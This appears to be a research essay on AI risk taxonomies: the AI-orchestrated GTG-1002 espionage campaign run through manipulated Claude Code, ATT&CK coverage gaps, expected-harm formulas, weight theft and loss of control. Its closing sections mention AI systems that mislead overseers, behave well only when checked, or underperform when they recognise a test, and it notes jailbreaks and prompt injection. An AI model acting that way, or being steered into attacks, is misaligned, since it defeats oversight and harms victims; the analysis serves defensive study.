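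Even then, the curve flattens towards the top. With k = 4, raising the rescaled product from 0 to 0.4 adds 0.80 to the score, but raising it from 0.6 to 1 adds only 0.07. The most severe risks end up with similar scores, the opposite of the emphasis Muhammad and colleagues intend. Later stages adjust the score for factors such as where a system is in use, but they start from a likelihood based on past reports. Rare or emerging risks may score 1 or 2 out of 5 for likelihood, and there are no reports from which to estimate the likelihood of a type of event that has never happened.

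## What technique counts miss in AI-run cyberattacks

A coverage map counts the techniques a defender is prepared for. Analysts also count the techniques an intruder uses, and they have usually taken a long list, spread over many stages of an attack, as a sign that the intruder has skill and money. In June 2026, Anthropic published evidence that this inference is unreliable when an AI system does much of the intruder's work.

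### Labelling 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study excludes other accounts banned in that period that lacked enough detail to label. Guru and colleagues summarised what each account's user had done, picked out the attack behaviour in the summary and matched it to ATT&CK version 18, then the current version. They report 13,873 observed actions, covering all 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had for company networks and 482 techniques, counting sub-techniques separately.

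That comes to only about 17 actions per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so each technique apparently counts about once per account, however often the user relied on it. But the attacker in the Mexican breach had Claude run thousands of commands. The figures therefore show which techniques people wanted help with, but not how heavily they used each one.

Most of the accounts wanted help with preparation. Claude helped 560 of the accounts (67%) write malware, and about 65% used it to hide files or code from security software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement between machines inside a victim's network. Lateral Movement, Privilege Escalation, Exfiltration and Impact together made up 8.7% of the observations.

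### Why the risk score adds its parts

Guru and colleagues also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. It has three parts: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the user asked for, and the observed or potential impact.

Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so if one of them is zero, the result is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack missing any of the three fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve a defender's attention, and they give two examples that multiplication would hide. In one, an inexperienced user playing with a coding agent ends up with a working attack program without meaning any harm. In the other, a criminal builds working malware that has no known victims yet.

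The table uses invented values between 0 and 1 and assumes that the three parts count equally.

| Invented account | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Added, out of 100 | Multiplied, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who makes an attack program by accident | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50 | 0 |
| Criminal with finished malware and no known victim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Attacker who is middling in every respect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

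Adding the parts of the score keeps the first two accounts visible. But the novice and the middling attacker get the same total for quite different reasons, so an analyst still has to look at the parts. Guru and colleagues also accept that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Adding has an advantage over multiplying for assessing rare events. Muhammad and colleagues' formula multiplies, so a kind of event with no past reports scores zero, however severe it would be.

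### Thirty techniques and the maximum score

The account with the highest score belonged to an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* dates the operation to September 2025 and describes the group as probably linked to China. It reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical firms and government bodies. Anthropic made the operation public that November. The attackers manipulated Claude Code into helping them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* (2025), the AI carried out 80–90% of the attack on its own, while people chose the targets and supervised the main points of escalation.

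The operation scored 100, but it used about as many techniques as dozens of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk. They counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which is more than the median account used. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques had a linear correlation of r = 0.27 with the risk score, so it can explain about 7% of the variation in scores (r²).

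Technical skill was an equally poor guide to risk. Because skill is part of the risk score, Guru and colleagues compared it with the rest of the score and found a correlation of 0.28. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Whether people used the chat window, the coding agent or the API made no measurable difference to risk either.

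These results are consistent with each other if the range of techniques comes from the model. Guru and colleagues point out that using 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation five years ago. Now a beginner can ask a model for help with all of them.

They attribute the top score to *orchestration*, or linking many steps of an attack into one operation. The group had built software that let Claude Code run security tools, read the results and decide what to try next. Most users in the study instead asked for code and then used it themselves.

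### Steps without the decisions between them

A list of techniques records the steps in an attack, but not who or what chose each step, how quickly the steps followed one another, or how many victims the attacker targeted at once. Suppose five people spend a month breaking into one company, and one person sets an AI agent to break into 30 companies over a weekend. If both use the same ten techniques, their lists are identical, but the second attack does far more damage and leaves each victim much less time to react.

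MITRE's record of the November case has the same limitation. It lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, and the accompanying sentences for 23 of them mention Claude Code, but only one of the 26 labels mentions AI. That label, Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence, means that the attackers got access to an AI model, and it would apply whatever they used the model for.

Some of the sentences do record who decided, but this doesn't affect the label. In one, Claude collected data "without human direction"; in another, a person reviewed and approved a report before the stolen data was sent out. The record's closest reference to orchestration is "simultaneous tool coordination", which appears under Compromise Infrastructure: Server, a technique for taking over other people's servers.

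MITRE's 26 labels also differ from Anthropic's 30, although MITRE worked from Anthropic's account of the operation. Guru and colleagues name three techniques that MITRE leaves out, two of which are ways of moving between machines (lateral movement). MITRE's summary mentions lateral movement, but none of its 26 labels belongs to that tactic, so an analyst who searched the labels for it would miss this campaign.

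Evidence that an AI chose an important step also comes from outside Anthropic. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* concludes that the Mexican breach stood out for "what the AI did without being asked" and not for its sophistication. Claude found the water utility's control systems unprompted, but that step gets the same ATT&CK label as it would if the attacker had told Claude exactly where to look.

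All 13,873 observations in Anthropic's study fitted an existing ATT&CK entry, but Anthropic found no identifier for an AI that links the steps, chooses between them and carries them out without a person. ATT&CK can therefore cover every observed step and still be incomplete. Models that describe a catastrophe as a chain of steps could have the same problem if they list the steps but not what connects them.

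### Weaknesses in the evidence

The same people designed the score and drew the conclusions from it. Because the score counts the model's contribution to the harm, an operation in which the AI did most of the work will score highly partly by design. The perfect 100 is therefore weak evidence that orchestration made the operation dangerous. The group's break-ins to government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries are better evidence of the danger.

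Guru and colleagues checked for one kind of circularity. When they removed technical skill from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). Removing the model's contribution would be a more informative test. If GTG-1002 still ranked near the top on threat profile and impact alone, the mismatch between its technique count and its danger would no longer depend on how much the model's contribution adds to the score.

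The choice of accounts may also have lowered the correlation. Anthropic left out accounts with thin records, which probably include many people who tried only one or two techniques. Cutting off one end of a range usually weakens a correlation, so r might be higher among all the banned accounts. But even if r were double, at 0.54, the number of techniques would leave about 70% of the variation unexplained.

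Anthropic can see only what people ask Claude to do. An attacker who wrote malware with Claude and then moved through the victim's network by hand, or with another company's model, would appear in the data as somebody who only wrote malware. So the 6.5% figure for lateral movement does not estimate how many attackers get that far. The study also treats each account as one actor, so a group that spread its work over several accounts would look like several smaller attackers.

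The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16 and the most common techniques hardly changed. Danger may have grown in ways that technique counts don't measure, which would fit the paper's main point. Anthropic may also have got better at finding dangerous users, which Guru and colleagues accept may have contributed. The published figures don't separate the two explanations.

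Finally, the claim that orchestration is a better measure of risk than the number of techniques rests mostly on one operation, GTG-1002. The weak correlation covers all 832 accounts, but it shows only that the number of techniques is a poor measure.

### Lateral movement as a warning sign

Some individual techniques were associated with higher risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no stronger marker. The highest-risk accounts were also three to five times as likely as the rest to use Claude for hands-on tasks such as extracting stored passwords from a computer's operating system or planting a hidden control page on a web server. Common techniques such as targeted phishing appeared about equally often among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts.

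A catalogue of techniques still helps if the analyst looks at which ones an attacker uses. Two accounts that each use 16 techniques are not equally worrying if one is already operating inside a victim's network. This is a reason to weight the entries.

The marker is fairly weak, though. An average of 56.4 is far below 100, so most accounts that used Claude for lateral movement did not resemble GTG-1002. Fewer than 12 accounts used one of the hands-on techniques, logging in to other machines remotely. Guru and colleagues say lateral movement, password extraction and hidden control pages carry the highest "per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If the formula gives extra points for these activities, the accounts that used them were bound to score higher.

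Anthropic expects even this signal to fade, because less skilled people are starting to use AI for the same tasks. Searches for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6% from the first half of the year to the second. But the late stages of an attack remained a small share of activity throughout, so the signal's decline is still a forecast.

### What MITRE added in October 2026

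Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to include categories that span its columns, so analysts can record when an AI chose the targets or ran a whole sequence of steps. By June 2026 Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE.

There is a serious case for leaving the catalogue as it is. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), written when the April version came out, explains that MITRE lists behaviour, not tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), which covers research published around the Black Hat security conference in August, also reports that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already face.

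Anthropic's data don't contradict this, since every action in them already had an ATT&CK label. The disagreement is about whether the catalogue should include speed and scale. Neither affects a rule that catches password theft, but defenders also need to know how quickly to respond to the alarm. A team that reviews alarms every morning may be adequate against a slow attacker but useless against a fast one.

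ATT&CK already had a few entries about attackers' use of AI. *Query Public AI Services*, for example, covers asking a chatbot for information about a target. It cites the North Korean group Kimsuky, which used language models to find think tanks and experts to target with phishing. Like the older entries, it describes a single step in an attack.

The October release, version 20, added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide, marks five new techniques and four new sub-techniques in the matrix for company networks. Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection are in the Execution column. Anti-Automation Evasion, which has two of the new sub-techniques, is in the Stealth column. The other two sub-techniques extend existing entries, and the other two techniques are in the later columns, between Credential Access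 and Impact.

The prompt injection entries fill a gap, because analysts can now label an attack like EchoLeak in either catalogue. But these entries describe attacks on an AI system that belongs to the victim. In the November operation and the Mexican breach, the attackers were the ones using the AI.

The release does not appear to close the gap that Anthropic described. MITRE kept the same 15 tactics, and its release notes list the same kinds of record as April's, with no category that spans tactics. Even if one of the new techniques under the later tactics concerns autonomous agents, an analyst would record it as a step towards one goal, such as collecting data. ATLAS comes closer with Deploy AI Agent, but that entry covers an agent running inside the victim's systems.

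Adding another technique would not solve the problem. If MITRE created one called AI Orchestration, the count for the November operation would rise from 30 to 31, still in the range of many medium-risk accounts. It would be more useful to record, for the campaign as a whole, who chose the targets, how much of the work went ahead without a person's approval, how many victims the attacker handled at once and how long it took. Much of this is public for the November operation.

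Attack Flow, a format from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense that is now in version 4, could record some of this missing information. It connects the evidence from an incident into a sequence and lets analysts add context. A list of techniques doesn't preserve that order. An analyst could also note at each link whether a person or an AI made the choice.

Getting the evidence is the harder problem. A victim's logs can show that the steps came very quickly, but not whether a person approved them. The company that runs the model has the conversation in which any approval was given. Anthropic is developing its own signals to detect long runs of autonomous activity and moments when the AI decides where to go next. MITRE would need such companies to publish what they find. It could record the AI's part in the November case because Anthropic had chosen to describe it.

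## Extending technique lists to catastrophic misuse

ATT&CK and ATLAS describe attacks on computer systems. In catastrophic misuse, the AI system is the attacker's tool, and the victims may never have used it. In October 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed that MITRE or the AI industry also catalogue such attacks.

### The IAPS proposal

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) sets out the idea of extending technique lists to catastrophic misuse. It distinguishes techniques with an "effect on model", such as getting past a chatbot's safeguards, from techniques with an "effect on world", which use a model to harm other people or systems. ATLAS mostly lists attacks on models. In 2023 its closest entry for harm to the world was a single technique, System Misuse for External Effect. The current entry,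 External Harms, is not much more detailed.

The new catalogue's tactics would be dangerous uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, influence operations and weapons research. Each tactic would contain techniques, and for cyberattacks Ee and colleagues suggest phishing at scale, malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection, and AI agents that find and exploit flaws on their own. Contributors would have to base entries on real events, demonstrations or research into what is possible.

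Ee and colleagues expect a shared vocabulary to make risk assessments easier to compare before companies release their models, and they want it to help the rest of society prepare. Many steps of a serious attack take place where an AI company can't see them. A bank or a hospital may be better placed to block one of these steps, and a developer that knows the steps can work out whom to warn.

Ee and colleagues rank the technique catalogue as the hardest to adopt of the three approaches they borrow from computer security, and they concede that it protects less well against unknown risks. A list of known methods doesn't help against a method nobody has thought of. They therefore recommend starting with general measures that help against any attack, such as monitoring, access controls and clear responsibility for decisions. NIST has already published detailed guidance on these.

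This weakness matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary crime. A bank that suffers a new kind of fraud can add it to the list and be ready for the next one, but a first catastrophe would do too much harm for that approach to be acceptable.

### How a chain becomes a risk estimate

A catalogue gives the steps of an attack names. To estimate the risk, somebody also has to judge how often people try the attack, how likely each step is to work and how much damage a success does:

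Expected harm per year = N × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × H

N is the number of attempts a year, each p is the chance that one step succeeds, and H is the average harm from a successful attack. The chances multiply because an attacker who fails at any step fails altogether. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies set for themselves.

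Suppose an attack has five steps, with success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7. Attackers try it 200 times a year, and each success costs the victim $3 million. The table shows what happens if AI makes some of the steps easier. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Chance that the whole attack succeeds | Successes per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 5.0 | $15.1 million |
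| First step rises to 0.99 | 0.0277 | 5.5 | $16.6 million |
| First three steps rise to 1 | 0.0700 | 14.0 | $42.0 million |
| Fourth step rises to 0.4 | 0.1008 | 20.2 | $60.5 million |

Raising the success rate at the fourth step quadruples the harm, while raising it at the first step increases harm by only a tenth, because most attackers already got through that step. Perfect help with the first three steps does less than moderate help with the fourth. A list of techniques would be the same in all four rows, so it would not show these differences.

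A defender has more choice about where to intervene, because halving the success rate of any step halves the attack's overall chance of success. It makes sense to choose the step that is easiest to block.

AI can also raise the number of attempts. If one person can have an agent run the whole sequence against many targets at once, N might rise tenfold with no change in the techniques, and the harm would rise in proportion. The formula can therefore account for the speed and scale that Anthropic found missing from ATT&CK labels.

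### When the steps are not independent

Anterola and colleagues point out that multiplying the success rates of an attack's steps gives the exact probability that the whole attack succeeds if each rate is the chance of success for attackers who have already completed the earlier steps. The result can be wrong when an analyst multiplies a rate from a survey of phishing by one from a test of password theft as if the steps were independent.

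If half of all attackers are experts who succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half are novices who succeed 10% of the time, the average success rate at each step is 50%. Multiplying that average across five steps gives a 3% chance of completing the attack. But the experts complete all five steps 59% of the time and the novices almost never do, so the true figure for the whole group is about 30%, more than nine times as high.

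The error can also be in the opposite direction. A noisy break-in may alert the defenders, so the attackers who got in most easily may have the hardest time afterwards.

Safeguards can also fail together. Ee and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident, in which one tsunami knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. A language model's safeguards may have a similar weakness. Suppose a model refuses to help with each of five steps 90% of the time. One attacker in 100,000 would get help with all five if the refusals were independent, but one in ten would if a single jailbreak worked for every step.

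Many steps also have alternatives. When an attacker can try several routes and needs only one to work, the chance for that step is:

p = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b) × …

where a, b and so on are the chances for each route. In the invented attack, two extra ways past the fourth step, each also with a 0.1 chance, would raise its rate from 0.1 to 0.271 and nearly triple the total. A catalogue with missing techniques therefore tends to produce estimates that are too low.

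### Cyber risk models built on ATT&CK

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published attempt to do this for cyberattacks. Murray works at SaferAI, a French non-profit. The paper models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between.

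For each attack, they went through the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had and kept only those where failure would make the whole attack fail. They split a tactic into techniques only where this would clearly improve the estimate, for example because AI helps with some of the techniques more than others. They had considered mapping every route through a typical network, but found too little data that detailed. So they used ATT&CK's tactics much more than its hundreds of techniques and sub-techniques.

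The researchers first estimated each attack without AI, using data from police, government agencies, security firms and the press. To account for AI, they used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Nine of the 43 invited security experts worked on one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They estimated how each part of the model would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task, and gave a range for each answer. Then they discussed their answers and estimated again.

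Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round for that scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. A simulation then repeatedly drew a value from each range and multiplied the values to produce a spread of possible losses for each attack.

With the AI models of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues trace this odd result partly to the simulated experts' estimates, which assumed that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts' ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average.

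In the small-company scenario, where human and simulated experts could be compared, their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

The formula also simplifies how the steps depend on each other. The experts estimated the chance of success at each tactic given success at the previous one, reasoning that an attacker who got that far must have passed all the earlier ones. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers need not follow ATT&CK's order, so success at one tactic doesn't guarantee success at those listed before it.

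Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts who disagree can point to the estimate they think is wrong, which is hard to do with a risk rated "high". The results also became outdated quickly. In the study, the best result on Cybench was about 55% of tasks solved, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had excluded the benchmark because AI could solve about 93%.

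Google DeepMind's framework measures how much time, skill and money each stage of an attack takes. Its lead author, Mikel Rodriguez, previously worked at MITRE. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack. They used expert interviews and records of past breaches to find the bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most. Then they tested a model on 50 unpublished hacking challenges aimed at those stages.

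The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50. That total is now outdated, but the breakdown by type of task is more useful. The model succeeded at 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, although evaluators had given exploitation much more attention.

A success rate may not reflect how much time and effort a step takes. A step that takes an expert six months but nearly always works has a success rate close to 1, yet the time required keeps most people from trying. If AI reduced the six months to a day, the number of attempts would rise.

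Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. This figure scales with their estimate of current harm, which is $500 billion but could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other inputs themselves to illustrate the method.

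About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware. The calculation assumes that AI gives defenders no help. If better defences stopped all the extra crime of these three kinds, $18.25 billion would remain.

The total is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Thousands of small frauds can have the same expected cost as one rare disaster, but a government would prepare for them differently. Anterola and colleagues compare their total with the $1 billion threshold in California's AI safety law, but note that the threshold applies to a single incident. Murray and colleagues see a related problem in their own work, where rare, extreme losses can account for much of the average and experts find them hard to judge. They suggest modelling these losses separately.

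The step rates did not affect the $67.9 billion total. For mid-level criminal groups, Anterola and colleagues multiplied rates borrowed from SaferAI's ransomware model, which gave a chance of about 0.084 that the whole chain would succeed. But government testers had already run Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it completed in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues used that result for their total and kept the multiplied rates as an illustration. The two numbers describe different attacks, and a simulated network is easier to study than a real victim. Still, there is less need to multiply guesses about the steps where someone can safely test the whole chain.

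The number of attempts is harder to estimate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no public source with complete data on the number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. Verizon's 2026 breach report covers more than 31,000 security incidents of all kinds, but an analyst can't learn from that total how many attackers used AI or how many attempts failed unnoticed. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) describes estimates of the likelihood of cyber losses in general as still largely qualitative.

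### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its abilities. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it further to remove its safeguards, so theft could be an early step in many kinds of misuse.

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published a catalogue of ways to steal model weights. According to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, the catalogue lists 38 attack vectors (routes by which a thief could reach the weights) in nine categories, including running unauthorised code and using stolen passwords or other credentials.

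*Securing AI Model Weights*, which the security company Irregular co-wrote, also estimates how feasible each route is for different attackers. These range from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, and the report defines five security levels to match. ATLAS grades the evidence that a technique works but doesn't record who could carry it out. Separating attackers by ability also avoids the error in the example of experts and novices, because an analyst can build a separate chain for each group.

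Weight theft is well suited to a catalogue of techniques. Stealing model weights is much like stealing any other valuable file, so ordinary espionage and crime provide evidence of how it is done. SecurityWeek reports that the RAND list includes examples of real, successful attacks. There is much less evidence about what a thief would do with a stolen model.

Murray and colleagues sorted their nine attacks by RAND's attacker levels, and Anterola and colleagues adapted the levels for criminals who use AI against third parties. RAND itself extended the framework to the research insights behind AI models, listing 44 attack vectors. It considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they are more widely distributed. Researchers seem to have reused the attacker levels more than the list of attack routes, perhaps because the levels apply to almost any kind of attack.

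### Biological misuse

Biological weapons are the hard case because few people have ever attempted such an attack. When Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their formula to biological weapons, they could not base any of its three terms on observation. There have been effectively no sophisticated attempts in modern times, nobody has observed a complete chain succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. They therefore assigned no values to attempts or harm.

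A cybersecurity analyst who estimates that 30% of attacks get past a certain step can check that figure against breach reports and correct it. A biosecurity expert who gives the same figure for a hypothetical attacker may be right, but has no record of attacks to check it against. Asking more experts and recording their disagreements is a more careful way to estimate the figure, but it doesn't test it.

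Some indirect evidence comes from a 2024 RAND exercise, cited by Anterola and colleagues, in which teams planned attacks with or without a language model. The plans made with the model were not significantly more viable. Anthropic later ran trials with experts, comparing scores on written protocols with and without its models. Scores with the model were 1.82 times as high for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high for Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and the dip with Opus 4.6 could both be noise. A model that recognises a test may also perform below its ability.

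The arithmetic of the invented chain shows why such results are hard to interpret. Some parts of a biological attack depend mainly on information, and others on materials, equipment and practical skill. Models already score near the top on tests of the information, but a large improvement in a step that was never the main obstacle adds little to the overall risk. Anterola and colleagues accept that physical and practical barriers still limit the risk, but warn against relying on them for long, because laboratory automation and specialised design software are weakening them. Some steps also have alternatives, so the difficulty of one route protects less than it seems to.

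No current biological test does what the simulated company network does for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole chain, that other organisations have validated and that the best models haven't already mastered. They could say what a common danger threshold should measure, but could not set one that is usable now.

### Whether to publish the steps

There is a good case for publishing ATT&CK in full, as MITRE does, because intruders already use the listed techniques and far more people defend networks than attack them. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first and publish later, which works because the maker can fix the flaw in the meantime.

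For a biological attack, both conditions may fail. Very few people know how to carry one out, so publishing a detailed list might teach more people than it warns. There may also be no quick repair. For attacks that are easy to carry out and hard to counter, Ee and colleagues recommend that a catalogue's owners consider sharing it only within a limited group, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies.

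The features that make ATLAS useful would make a similar list for catastrophic misuse more dangerous. An attacker could learn from its procedures and maturity levels which methods had worked, and how. Defenders could use success rates to identify the hardest step, but attackers could use them to see where they need help. A public list could also end up in the training data of future models, from which Ee and colleagues want developers to remove research on making or enhancing pathogens.

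Ee and colleagues worry about aggregating this material, even if many of the individual facts are already in the scientific literature. Collecting scattered facts, putting them in order and marking the ones that work is much of the labour of planning an attack.

Secrecy also makes a list harder to check. Outsiders could find wrong identifiers and doubtful grades in ATLAS because MITRE publishes the file. Errors in a closed list could last for years, and outsiders would find it hard to contradict a company that claimed to cover every entry.

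One compromise would be to publish the names of the broad stages and restrict the details to vetted testers. The names would be enough to compare companies' safeguards without revealing how to complete a stage. A company could still overstate its protection, as it can with green cells on a coverage map, so the vetted testers would have to check its claims and the public would have to trust the testers.

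### DISARM and the fraud framework

The ATT&CK format has already left computer security at least twice, in both cases for fields with plenty of recorded events.

DISARM is a catalogue of methods used in influence operations, such as covert propaganda campaigns on social media. It grew out of AMITT, a list that researchers with a background in computer security published in 2019. They kept the layout of tactics and techniques but needed different columns, including ones for developing narratives and maximising a campaign's exposure.

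The European External Action Service, the European Union's diplomatic service, used DISARM to label the techniques in 100 incidents for its first report on foreign information manipulation, in February 2023. This let its analysts compare campaigns by different states in the same terms, but it doesn't show that another team would have chosen the same labels. Influence operations consist largely of things that honest campaigners do, such as writing posts and choosing an audience, so a DISARM label can describe the behaviour accurately without showing whether anyone did something wrong.

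MITRE's fraud framework is newer. Sundar wrote in *Fight Fraud with Threat-Informed Defense* (May 2025) that financial fraud had no comprehensive list comparable to ATT&CK. MITRE released one, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), on April 9, 2026 (MITRE, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data*, fraud investigators and security analysts had historically worked separately, with different tools and terms. MITRE wanted both groups to describe a case in the same way.

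Trifiletti's *Banks Unite to Fight Financial Fraud with a Common Language* describes scammers who faked Chase Bank's phone number and convinced people that their accounts were compromised. A fraud like this may involve no break-in at the bank, so a security team watching the network could miss it.

F3 has only seven tactics, of which five share names with ATT&CK tactics and two are new. Positioning covers what a fraudster does after gaining access to prepare for the theft, such as collecting or changing data, and Monetization covers turning stolen access into usable money. SecurityWeek reports that MITRE changed the definitions of the five tactics with shared names, so an analyst who merges fraud cases with ordinary intrusions could count two different things under Initial Access.

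The loss figures show the same difficulty. Help Net Security puts US financial fraud losses for 2024 at $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues use what appears to be the same number, from the FBI's internet crime complaints, as a minimum for cybercrime losses. MITRE puts the cost of fraud to banks that year at $13.7 billion.

Blaze Information Security's *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework* lists JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Lloyds Banking Group and Standard Chartered among the organisations that worked on F3. Their involvement shows that large banks wanted a common vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence that their investigators now use one. After eight months, it is too early to know whether F3 has helped anyone stop a fraud.

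Even wide use would not settle that question. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 325 large and medium-sized companies, in which 81% used ATT&CK but only 57% found it helpful for identifying gaps in their security tools. Many respondents had trouble connecting its techniques to their own products and data. Fraud teams could have the same trouble, though a bank at least sees a steady supply of cases and can use them to find out.

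## Loss of control and harms without an attacker

Fraud suits the ATT&CK format because fraudsters have clear goals, try repeatedly, and must complete steps that a bank can block. Loss of control may lack any of these features.

### Four conditions for a technique list

MITRE designed ATT&CK to describe events from the attacker's perspective, to draw on real-world use of attack techniques, and to be specific enough to connect an attacker's action to a defence.

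- **An agent with goals.** MITRE expects the goals that form its columns to change little, because intruders will probably go on wanting the same things.
- **Repeated observations.** MITRE draws mostly on public reports of incidents and tries to leave out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use.
- **Separable steps.** ATT&CK originally treated collecting data and sending it out as one tactic. MITRE split them because they happen at different times and defenders can detect them in different places.
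- **Defenders who can act on each step.** If nobody can detect or block a step, its entry is only a description.

Ordinary data theft meets all four. Whether loss of control does depends on the kind. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, review the definitions in use and report a distinction between active forms, in which an AI system undermines the people in charge of it, and passive forms, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

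| Condition | Active loss of control | Passive loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with goals | The AI system, though its goals may be unknown | None needed |
| Repeated observations | Tests and small accidents, but no catastrophe | Many signs of reliance, but no agreed point at which control is gone |
| Separable steps | Probably, if the system has to obtain passwords or copy itself | Few, since each decision to rely on the system may be sensible |
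| Defenders who can act | The operator, while it can still see and stop the system | Often nobody in particular |

Active loss of control comes fairly close to meeting the conditions. It falls short mainly because AI systems' goals are hard to know in advance. MITRE can treat intruders' goals as stable because defenders have watched people steal data for decades, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems. Barrett and colleagues describe a developer who intends to train a system for one objective but rewards it for a slightly different one. If tests can't distinguish the two, the difference appears only in use. A catalogue's editors would have to choose its columns without knowing which goals such systems will have.

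### From target to actor

The AI system was the attacker's target in EchoLeak and the attacker's tool in the Mexican breach. In active loss of control, the AI system itself acts in ways that neither its operator nor any outsider wants.

Public records rarely separate these roles, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) does. It contains 487 public records of events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. The system acted in 380 of them and was the target in 69. In 36 a person acted on its output, and in the other two someone only drew a response from it. Kumar, HN and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

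"Acted" is a broad term that covers even software fetching a web address without a person choosing to, so an assistant that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction can count as having acted. Kumar and colleagues mark the role as debatable in 113 records, although the registry is designed to show who did what.

The early columns of a matrix are much less useful when the AI system is the actor. An agent doesn't need Reconnaissance or Initial Access if its operator has already given it an account, tools and a description of the network. An employee who steals from an employer also starts with this kind of access.

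Defenders also have less reliable evidence about an AI agent than about an intruder. Security teams usually learn about an intruder from logs that the intruder didn't write, although a skilled intruder may tamper with them. Some of the evidence about an agent is the agent's own account of its work. Barrett and colleagues include cases in which a system gives its overseers inaccurate information, or behaves well only while it is likely to be checked.

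Finally, a company loses almost nothing by locking out an intruder, but switching off an agent also stops the work it does. The more useful the agent, the more reluctant its operator will be to switch it off on weak evidence.

### The Rogue Agents entry

OWASP's agentic list of December 2025 dedicates its tenth entry, Rogue Agents, to "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", according to the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

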